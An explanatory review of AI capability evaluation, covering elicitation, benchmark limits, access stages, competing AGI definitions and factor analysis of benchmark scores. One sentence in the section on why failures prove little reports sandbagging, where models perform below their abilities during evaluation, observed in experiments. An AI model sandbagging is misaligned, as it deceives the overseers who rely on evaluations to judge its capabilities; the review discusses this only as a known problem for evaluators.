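# Evidence for general-purpose AI capability, and the gap between laboratory and public evaluation

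## What is a capability, and who can test for it?

Capability evaluation means measuring what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. AI companies, government institutes, academics and independent testing groups all do it. Companies and governments rely partly on the results to decide whether a new model is fit for release, and forecasters use them to judge how fast the technology is advancing.

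Testing is simplest when a system does only one thing. A program that plays Go or scores loan applications is a narrow system, which performs well only on the task, or small family of tasks, its developers built it for. A general-purpose system performs competently across many different kinds of task, including some its developers did not have in mind. The usual example is the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from enormous quantities of text, mostly by predicting the next word, and the same model can then draft a contract or debug a program. Establishing what such a system can do is hard, and the people best placed to find out usually work for the company that made it.

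### Models, systems and benchmarks

The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes in a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. Training sets the function's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those scores. The function cannot produce a sentence by itself. Other software has to split the user's text into tokens, choose the next token from the scores, and run the function again for each further token. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) count only the core function as the model and treat the rest as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone is inspecting antiques. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. Whatever stays fixed across every evaluation might as well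 count as part of the model, and a sufficiently elaborate scaffold in effect makes a new model.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, such as a web browser, and lets it act over many steps, for example by feeding each result back to it. A system is a model together with its scaffold and anything else the developer has added, such as filters for harmful content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

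A model and the system built around it can have different capabilities. A model with no browser cannot report this morning's news, but a system that gives it one can. Conversely, if a content filter caught every piece of malware that a model wrote, the system could not supply malware, but the model could still write it. Harding and Sharadin call such an ability masked.

A task is a piece of work, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets different researchers compare systems. Whoever builds one has to decide which tasks will represent the ability and what will count as success, and both choices can go wrong. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If his examiners only have Yuan vases, his score is evidence of his ability with Ming vases only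 to the extent that the two kinds are alike. GPT-4 once seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates because the scoring rule could not handle a superficial change in how it formatted its code. Most abilities have no benchmark, and some, such as organising a particular person's calendar, are unlikely to get one.

### From performance to capability

A capability is something a system can reliably do under suitable conditions, whereas performance is what it did in one test. Researchers usually infer capability from performance casually, a habit that *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) criticises. The paper distinguishes three claims that need different evidence: that a model completely lacks a capability, that it has the capability partly, and that it has it robustly.

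Harding and Sharadin build their definition of a capability by revising a simpler one that they think most practitioners hold. Under the simpler definition, a model can do something if it reliably does it under some set of conditions. A model that fails on a badly worded prompt may still meet this definition, because another prompt may work. But the definition does not rule out answers that are correct by coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add.

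Real cases are similar. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples to defeat the shortcuts. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions that researchers were using to study its causal reasoning. This is an example of contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them get into the training data.

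Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly:

*A model M can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across the relevant queries: if M's output is best explained by its being directed at X, then M succeeds at X.*

"Trying" is shorthand for the clause about explanation and does not imply a will or an inner life. They propose a behavioural test for it. If a model is trying to add, its output should change when the input changes in a way that matters, such as from 23 to 24, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter, such as from "+" to "plus". An output that passes both checks counts as an attempt at addition, even if the sum is wrong. The evaluator discards outputs that are not attempts, counts the successes among the rest, and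 repeats this under several sets of conditions. The results under the best set determine whether the model has the capability.

This clarifies elicitation, which means getting a system to show its best performance through prompts, tools, computing time and further training. Some methods, such as including a few solved examples in a prompt, make a model more likely to attempt the right task. Others, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, make an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries. On this account the underlying capability survives, which fits the fact that a clever prompt or a little further training can often restore the behaviour. Strictly, further training produces a different model, but if a tiny amount is enough, the original very probably had the capability already.

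The account has soft spots, and its authors name several of them. The behavioural test cannot separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour. For translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. If a model only tries on a narrow range of queries, throwing away the rest leaves little evidence. Perfect refusal training is the most awkward case. A model that could never attempt hate speech would seem to have lost the ability, and yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. (They suggest an amendment that looks at which actions are practically available to the model.)

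The word "reliably" also leaves the required success rate undefined. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a threshold on the probability of success, high enough to exclude lucky guesses. The right threshold depends on the purpose. Someone hiring a bookkeeper wants it very high, but a seriously harmful ability may call for a low one because even occasional success may be too much.

### Why success proves more than failure

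If a language model correctly multiplies two random eight-digit numbers without a calculator, luck and memory can't plausibly explain it, because there are about eight quadrillion such pairs, far more than any training data could cover. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the model can't multiply them. The prompt may have pushed it to answer at once, and it might have found the product if it had written out its working.

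The asymmetry follows from the definition. A model has a capability if it can succeed under *some* suitable set of conditions, so finding one such set is enough to establish it. To show that a model lacks the capability, an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, tool and computing budget, which nobody can do. Even within a single set of conditions, failures are weak evidence unless there are many of them. Twenty failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 14%.

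A model can also fail a test for reasons other than lacking the capability being tested. It may go wrong at step four of a task because of an error at step two. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, tests a step with nothing supplied, with correct results from the earlier steps, and with corrupted ones. If supplying the correct results removes the failure, the problem came from an earlier step. Bengio and colleagues mention a more troubling cause, "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its abilities during an evaluation. Researchers have observed this in experiments.

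A long run of varied failures, after serious efforts at elicitation, is still a good reason to doubt that a capability is there, but collecting that evidence takes far more work than recording a success.

A single success doesn't show how often the model would succeed again. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) runs each task three times. It reports the share of tasks with at least one success as the ceiling of capability, and the share with three successes as the floor of reliability. The two can be far apart. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the ceiling is 87.5% and the floor is 12.5%.

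The distinction also helps when performance falls. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that solves nine out of ten tasks on every attempt. In one scenario, under a harder setting, it solves six tasks every time and the other four never. In another, it still solves nine tasks at least once in four attempts, but none of them every time. An average pass rate would not show that the model can no longer do three of the tasks in the first case, but has become unreliable at tasks it can still do in the second.

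### Fixed targets and open-ended ones

Most of these problems are smaller for a narrow system, such as one that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. Its developers train it on past applicants whose outcomes they know, hold back some of the records, and then compare its predictions on those records with what happened. According to Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, this works because the target is obvious from the task on which the developers trained the system, the range of inputs has known limits, and another evaluator with the same data and metric can reproduce the result. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) similarly argue in *Just aware enough* that specialised systems are easier to monitor because their scope and performance criteria are constrained. The purpose of such tests is clear, though they can still go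 wrong, for instance if the held-back records do not resemble next year's applicants.

A general-purpose system has no such target. It is trained to predict missing or upcoming words, which is not what anyone ultimately wants from it. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks", but doesn't list them. So evaluators choose broad qualities, such as reasoning or linguistic understanding, and select questions to represent them. Wang and colleagues call the link between such scores and performance on specific real-world tasks "often quite tenuous". Prompting and further training weaken that link further, because each can make the same model behave quite differently.

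They conclude that regulators should mostly look at uses and consequences instead of models. This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe or fit for every purpose, because nobody can test every purpose. It is a weaker argument against using positive findings. If a model designs a working cyberattack in a test, a regulator learns something important before anyone has decided which products will use the model.

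### Who can test, and at what stage

What an evaluator can learn depends on when they get access and how much they are allowed to change. The stages below are the usual ones, although a developer can skip some and many models never reach the last. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. An API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers.

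| Stage | Who can normally test | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint in training | The developer | Everything, including the training itself |
| Internal use | The developer; contracted evaluators and government institutes, if the developer lets them in | For the developer, everything; for the others, whatever the agreement allows |
| Restricted release | The same, plus selected customers and researchers | Prompts, and often the scaffold |
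| Public product or API | Anyone, including academics and ordinary users | In the product, mainly prompts; through the API, also the scaffold and some settings |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Prompts, scaffold, further training and the model's internals |

Testing starts well before a model is finished. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers typically alternate between further training and tests until the results meet their specifications. Developers also know what went into the training data, so they can check for contamination much more easily. Outsiders have to infer it, for example by giving the model part of a test question and seeing whether it completes the rest from memory.

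Users of the public product see the model through layers that they did not choose and often cannot identify, even though this stage looks the most open. These layers may include hidden instructions before the user's first message, filters on input and output, and calls to other software that the interface does not display. Harding and Sharadin think that this seriously hinders evaluation. The record of a test may also be incomplete, because providers of closed models may not hand over the full transcript. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that transcripts contain evidence of capability even on benchmarks where scores no longer separate the models. In some domains, that evidence was in the model's reasoning and tool use, not in its messages.

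Downloadable weights remove most of these obstacles. An academic can retrain the model, strip out its refusals or study its internal workings without asking permission, and is limited mainly by hardware and money.

A well-documented success is equally strong evidence of a capability whether a student gets it through a public product or the developer gets it in-house. A failure is weaker evidence of a limit when the evaluator could vary fewer conditions, so public testing is good at showing what a model can do but poor at showing that it can do no more.

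An unreleased model is one that outsiders cannot use, though its laboratory may be using it and may have tested it. In July 2025 an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, a gold-medal score. Outsiders learned that one result but could not run their own tests. A released product with millions of users may also be untested at a particular job, because nobody has thought to try it. Developers keep many internal results private, so when a laboratory has published nothing about a model's ability in some area, outsiders cannot tell whether it has tested for that ability.

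## What would show that a system is general rather than narrow?

The phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks" in the European Union's AI Act leaves open which tasks count, how many there must be, and how well a system has to do them. Researchers have tried to settle these questions, mostly in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do more or less what a human mind can. Some take a long list of things the system does well as evidence of generality. Others would ignore most of that list and look at how the system learns something unfamiliar. This disagreement is partly why some serious people could argue in 2026 that AGI had already arrived while others argued that nobody could ever build it.

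### Breadth and level of performance

The best-known scale is the Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise it as a combination of breadth and performance. Breadth is the range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, on which a system reaches a target level. Performance is measured against people who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. An "Emerging" system, one level below Competent, performs about as well as an unskilled person. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as a narrow Virtuoso system. The chatbots of about 2024 reached only Emerging AGI.

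To show that a system is Competent AGI, evaluators would have to show that it does at least as well as the median skilled person on most kinds of mental work. Nobody has a list of all the kinds, so it is hard to tell whether a system has covered most of them. No human meets this standard either. The median translator is usually bad at organic chemistry, and the median chemist can't draft a will. Under a strict reading of the scale, a system could be more versatile than any living person and still not qualify.

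Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a different complaint, which is that Morris and colleagues split systems into narrow and general when generality comes in degrees. They propose five levels above zero:

1. mastery of one task, such as a single game
2. mastery of a family of closely related tasks
3. success in several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic
4. success in the majority of human cognitive domains
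5. the entire range of human cognitive tasks

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality, AlphaGo is at level 1 and a Waymo self-driving car is at level 2. This seems right, since driving involves many tasks but a Waymo car is no use for anything else. The scale is less helpful higher up. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a web browser, are both at level 3, and the improvement appears only on the separate scales for autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals. Getting from level 3 to level 4 also depends on how one counts domains. A system may have mastered most domains if law counts as one, but perhaps not if law counts as thirty.

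### A profile of human abilities

One option is to borrow the list of abilities that psychologists have already chosen for testing people, as *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities based on about a century of statistical work on human test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. The abilities are divided into narrower ones with example tasks. A grader judges how much of each ability the system has, using the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions.

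| Ability | GPT-4 (2023), out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

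Developers have replaced both models since, so the table is history. It is still a good example of how much depends on the arithmetic.

GPT-5's total of 57% was more than double GPT-4's, but GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. The tasks that test this are easy for people, such as recalling the plot of a film from last weekend or continuing to use a format that a colleague explained earlier in the week. A perfect score on them would have raised GPT-5's total only to 67%, so a complete inability to retain anything new lowers a system's total by ten points, as much as moderate weaknesses across a few other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could total 90% and still have a kind of amnesia because it has no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

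Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the averaging is at fault, because it lets strengths make up for any weakness. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. As percentages, GPT-5's scores give:

(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

A geometric mean is zero if any one score is zero. Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% only because the calculation replaces zero with one in a million so that the formulas still work. The result depends heavily on that choice. It would be about 31% with one in a thousand and about 8% with one in a billion.

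The geometric mean exposes GPT-5's gap in memory storage but is too sensitive to it. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on storing memories, its geometric mean would have jumped from zero to about 39%, while its average would have risen by a tenth of a point. Neither number measures the difference to a user, which would be almost nothing. Fourati prefers a compromise that averages over a range of means from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. In its favour, he points out that 24% is much closer than the plain average to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning test, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since the two scales are unrelated and there is no particular reason to expect their percentages to agree.

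The result also depends on how the abilities are divided. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated storing and retrieving memories as one ability, GPT-5 would have scored 4 out of 20 on it, the table would contain no zero, and the geometric mean of the nine abilities would be about 54%, with no change in the model. Dividing the abilities more finely has the opposite effect. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning, for instance, includes a zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. No average can determine whether a particular gap disqualifies a system, so the profile of separate scores is more useful than any total.

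Memory may not have to be inside the model, either. Developers can save notes from past conversations and insert them into new ones, and users can paste in whole documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strong working memory to make up for a missing long-term one. They think this is expensive and breaks down when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. But a product that can discuss last weekend's film because its software kept a summary has passed the task, even though the model has stored nothing. Evaluators therefore have to say whether they are grading the model or the product.

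A test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can learn a lot from a short vocabulary test. Showing that AI scores correlate in this way requires separate statistical evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by testing many narrow abilities directly, which requires less extrapolation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google researchers, takes a similar approach and sets out a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

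### Learning something new

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that what a system can already do is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can get high skill at almost any fixed task by supplying enough examples or building in enough knowledge, so the result may reflect the developer's effort more than the system's intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two players reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million, they are equally good at chess, but the first learns far more efficiently.

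To test this, Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every test puzzle is meant to be new to the solver and to require only knowledge that Chollet believes humans have from birth, such as the idea of an object. By this standard, a system would show general intelligence by mastering unfamiliar tasks with about as little preparation as a person needs.

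Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have risen quickly. According to Fourati, GPT-5 got about 10% in 2025 and the more expensive GPT-5 Pro about 18%. The most recent figure here is less well sourced. Meulendijks, who describes himself as a future historian, lists GPT-5.5 at 85% on the April 2026 leaderboard, about the same as the average human.

If that figure is right, the puzzles no longer separate the best models from ordinary people. This doesn't show that the models learn as efficiently as people do, because a score only records how many puzzles a system solved. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency, measured by cost, differed more than a thousandfold. Cost is an imperfect measure of the efficiency Chollet had in mind, since it mostly reflects computing during the test. Assessing that efficiency also requires knowing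 how many similar puzzles a system had practised on, which usually only its developer knows.

ARC-AGI may also be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of AGI definitions and finds that those based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's can be so tight that the benchmark measures skill at just one class of abstract puzzle. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) gives some support to the second concern. It compares models' ARC-AGI results with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The model with the higher ARC-AGI score was often not the one people preferred. Popularity is a poor test of generality, since people may vote for a pleasant style, but the paper also found no reliable link between ARC-AGI scores and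 performance on several practical tasks, including extracting names from text.

### Generality without intelligence

Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence. Doing so usually involves assuming that a fixed set of tasks can represent it, or that some hidden property inside the system explains its success. They think that neither assumption is necessary. An evaluator can define generality as expected performance over an environment of tasks:

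*G(M) = the average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q*

Here *f(t)* is model *M*'s score on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* is the probability of meeting each task. The evidence for generality is then a high average score on a large and varied sample of tasks.

Dhar and colleagues argue that an average score is not enough, because it hides where the failures are. For example, two systems might be tested on tasks spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10. System A succeeds at every task up to difficulty 5 and at nothing harder, while System B succeeds half the time at every level, including the trivial ones. Both average 50%, but a user can rely on A within its limits and can't rely on B for anything. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success against difficulty, calculate how widely the successes spread, and use one divided by that spread as a measure of generality. By their formula A scores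 0.31 and B 0.15, which correctly ranks A as more general.

However, this measure can give a more capable system a lower score. A system C that does everything from 0 to 10 has the largest spread of successes, so it scores 0.11, below both A and B, even though it can do everything they can. The formula therefore only makes sense for comparing systems of equal overall ability, and an evaluator has to report the score together with the average. The underlying idea is sound, because reliability on easy tasks is part of what people mean by general competence.

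The larger difficulty is *Q*. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample at the time of evaluation, but representative of what? A sample of office work favours language models much more than a sample that includes hospital wards and building sites. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had an answer to this in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they included every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

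*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

The Legg–Hutter score is a sum over all environments *μ*. *V* is how well the agent *π* does in each one, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. Including every environment removes the need to choose a sample, but nobody can calculate the score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. It is still useful as a definition of the target, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it that way, treating progress as an increase in a hypothetical Legg–Hutter score.

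Legg proposed a much simpler practical criterion in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no set of tests could cover everything people do. If a system matched human performance across a broad set, people should then look for ordinary mental tasks at which it still failed. If they tried hard and found none, it would be an AGI for practical purposes. This handles the problem of the missing list quite well, because evaluators don't have to write one in advance. But they do have to search competently. For example, they would only discover that a system has trouble remembering the previous week if they tested it for more than a week.

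### Doing the work without having seen the answer

Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, is also sceptical of intelligence tests. He thinks they have a poor record, because researchers invent a task that seems to need intelligence and then, when a machine does it, decide that it didn't. He would instead require robust performance of real work, and he borrows his methods from data scientists, who have to show a bank or an insurer that a model will keep working well after deployment.

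One of these methods separates training from testing by date. Hawkins's example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined earlier ideas and needed no laboratory work. Evaluators would train a system only on material from before the paper's publication, supply the relevant earlier research, and see whether the system could produce something equivalent. In another test, evaluators would remove a subject from all the training text in one language, then ask the system to write a textbook on it in that language. A third puts the system in a simulated office job where the rules occasionally conflict. A good worker would notice the conflict and ask for more information or refer the case to a manager. Hawkins would also vary how much help the system gets. The easiest version of the office task includes a warning about which rules may conflict and what to do if they do, while the hardest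 includes only an instruction to follow the manual.

As The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 in "'It's Soon'", Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested a more ambitious test with the same logic: train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

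Success would be extraordinary evidence of originality if the training data contained no later physics, but only in one field, so breadth would still need separate tests. Failure would show little, because almost every person would fail too and a system limited to text from before 1911 would have far less to learn from than a modern one. The system would also differ from the models people use, so the result would mostly be about the training method. Only someone able to train a large model from scratch could run the test. The same applies to Hawkins's tests with restricted training data, though an outsider could run his simulated office on any public model.

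### The argument that general intelligence has already arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (February 2026), answers yes. The four work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Their main argument is that machines should be held to the same standard as individual people. Nobody knows everything or is good at every task, yet we don't doubt that our neighbours have general intelligence. We also judge them by their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads.

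Chen and colleagues' argument uses three tiers of evidence, according to Johnson, writing for their university. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what a Turing test checks. In that test, a judge has to tell from text alone whether a correspondent is human. (In a March 2025 study at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.) The next tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is more evidence than we ask of each other.

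They anticipate many objections. One is that models need far more examples than a child does, and they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who took a year. This directly contradicts Chollet, and no test result could settle the disagreement, because both sides could accept the same facts about how the systems learn. Another objection is that models don't set their own goals, and they answer that an oracle that spoke only when consulted could still be intelligent. They also cite Stephen Hawking to argue that a system could be intelligent without a body.

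Several philosophers replied within days in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story noted that the definition seems to shift, because the authors define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it an anthropocentric bias when a critic mentions a human ability that involves the body. Will Conner thought it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains and form new goals in new situations, and he thought the authors only asserted the opposite with their oracle example.

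Story's point is the more damaging of the two, and the Hendrycks table makes it more concrete. If the standard is "almost all cognitive tasks", a system that can't remember what happened yesterday fails a large group of tasks that nearly every adult finds easy. Chen and colleagues' tiers consist of achievements, and it is hard to see how this failure would count against a system that had enough of them. Their best answer would be that people with severe amnesia can still have general intelligence. This is true, but it also shows that they are asking whether a system has the right sort of mind, not whether it can do what people generally do.

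Tim Maudlin objects, in the same comments, that behaviour can't define intelligence. A big enough look-up table could in principle hold a good reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. We infer intelligence from a person's behaviour partly because we know they have a human brain and aren't reading the answers off a phone. We know different things about machines, and taking them into account isn't bias. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, a theory of mind that not everyone accepts.

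Maudlin is right that different processes can produce the same outputs, but his argument is weaker as a reason to doubt what a system can *do*. If a machine answered every new question correctly, an employer or a regulator would have to treat it as capable, however it worked internally. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that Chen and colleagues use "general intelligence" and "AGI" interchangeably.

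The most empirical reply came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in *Nature*. They say AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have substituted high scores on tests that developers can train for. In one experiment they cite, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often agreed, but comparing only the verdicts would not have shown that people tended to hold back when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models gave confident answers.

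That is a good example of the kind of failure Hawkins's office simulation would catch, and it is relevant to a system's capability as well as to its internal workings. Some of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' other evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how fast firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do. They also play down AI solutions to open mathematical problems, partly because some of those problems were obscure. That part of their reply is now out of date, because AI systems solved much more famous problems later in 2026.

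A few critics reject benchmark performance as evidence of generality. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better benchmark scores are no evidence that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the available benchmarks don't test for all of them. This objection leaves room for better tests. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, arguing that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system it would have to reproduce. Someone who is sure of this will not accept any performance, however broad, as evidence of general intelligence.

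### Evidence that all the standards would accept

Some critics hold that no behaviour would be enough to show generality. The other standards overlap more than one would expect from the arguments about them, and none treats brilliance in one field as proof. Morris and colleagues class AlphaGo as narrow, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place it at the bottom of their scale, and Chen and colleagues say that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic.

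To satisfy nearly everyone, evaluators might test one system on several hundred tasks drawn at random from many occupations and everyday life, all written after the system's training ended. They would not let its developers adjust it between tasks. Each task would come with the instructions and the few examples that a new employee would get. Some would take weeks and depend on remembering earlier tasks. The evaluators would repeat every task several times, include plenty of easy ones, and give the same tasks to ordinary adults and to people skilled in each job.

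If a system matched skilled people on most work and nobody could find an ordinary mental task it failed, it would meet Morris and colleagues' percentile standard and have no gaps in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile of abilities. Chollet would also ask how much preparation it had needed, and Dhar and colleagues would want the results broken down by difficulty. Chen and colleagues would consider this standard far too high, while Hassabis might still require a great discovery.

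Even without the full trial, repeated success by the same system on new tasks in several unrelated fields, with little preparation, is evidence of generality on all of these accounts. The evidence gets stronger as the fields get further apart. The hardest condition to check is whether the tasks are new to the system. Even when a task is written on the morning of the test, outsiders can rarely find out how many similar tasks the system was trained on.

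## Do scores on many tests reveal one general capability?

Without a trial like that, researchers can still look for patterns in the thousands of existing benchmark scores. One strong pattern is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks test quite different things. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

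This suggests that the benchmarks might all measure one general capability, which some models have more of than others. If so, a single number could summarize most of the information in a table of scores.

### From correlated scores to a common factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people and proposed that one hidden quantity, *g* or general intelligence, contributed to performance on every mental test. Factor analysis is the statistical method for finding a few such hidden quantities, or factors, that could explain the correlations between tests. It treats the rest of each score as specific to that test. To apply it to AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls this analogy "mathematical (rather than cognitive)", which is a useful warning because factor analysis can be applied to any table of numbers.

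Researchers usually report how much of the variance, or variation between models, a factor explains. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models' scores on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, two levels of maths, programming and graduate-level science. He rescaled each benchmark to have a variance of one, so the total variance was five. He then used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to find the weighted sum of the scores that explains the most variance. It explained 4.5 of the five, or 90%. With five unrelated benchmarks and many models, the figure would be about 20%. In studies of people, it is typically 40–60%.

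These percentages are mostly the correlations in another form. If every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component explains this share of the variance:

*(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K*

Five tests with correlations of 0.875 give Krakauer's 90%. Fifteen tests with Epoch's median of 0.73 would give about 75%.

Other researchers have analysed larger collections of scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac later found a general factor that affected every benchmark they used. Three publications cover newer models: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), and Epoch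 AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Greg Burnham.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | Tasks from one large suite | 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Burnham | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
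| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | 65 | 163 | Almost 70% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and Burnham had to estimate many missing scores. But they point to one dominant factor in every collection except the earliest and smallest of the larger ones.

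A single general factor usually doesn't explain all the patterns in the scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor but also extra links between tests with similar content, such as maths questions in different benchmarks. Burnham found a second component, of borderline statistical significance, that was associated with being good at operating computers and bad at vision and very hard maths. He named it "Claudiness" after a colleague recognised the description as fitting Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

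### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most models have not taken most tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Testers rarely give old models new tests that they would fail completely, or new models old tests that they would answer almost perfectly. This makes it hard to compare models released several years apart.

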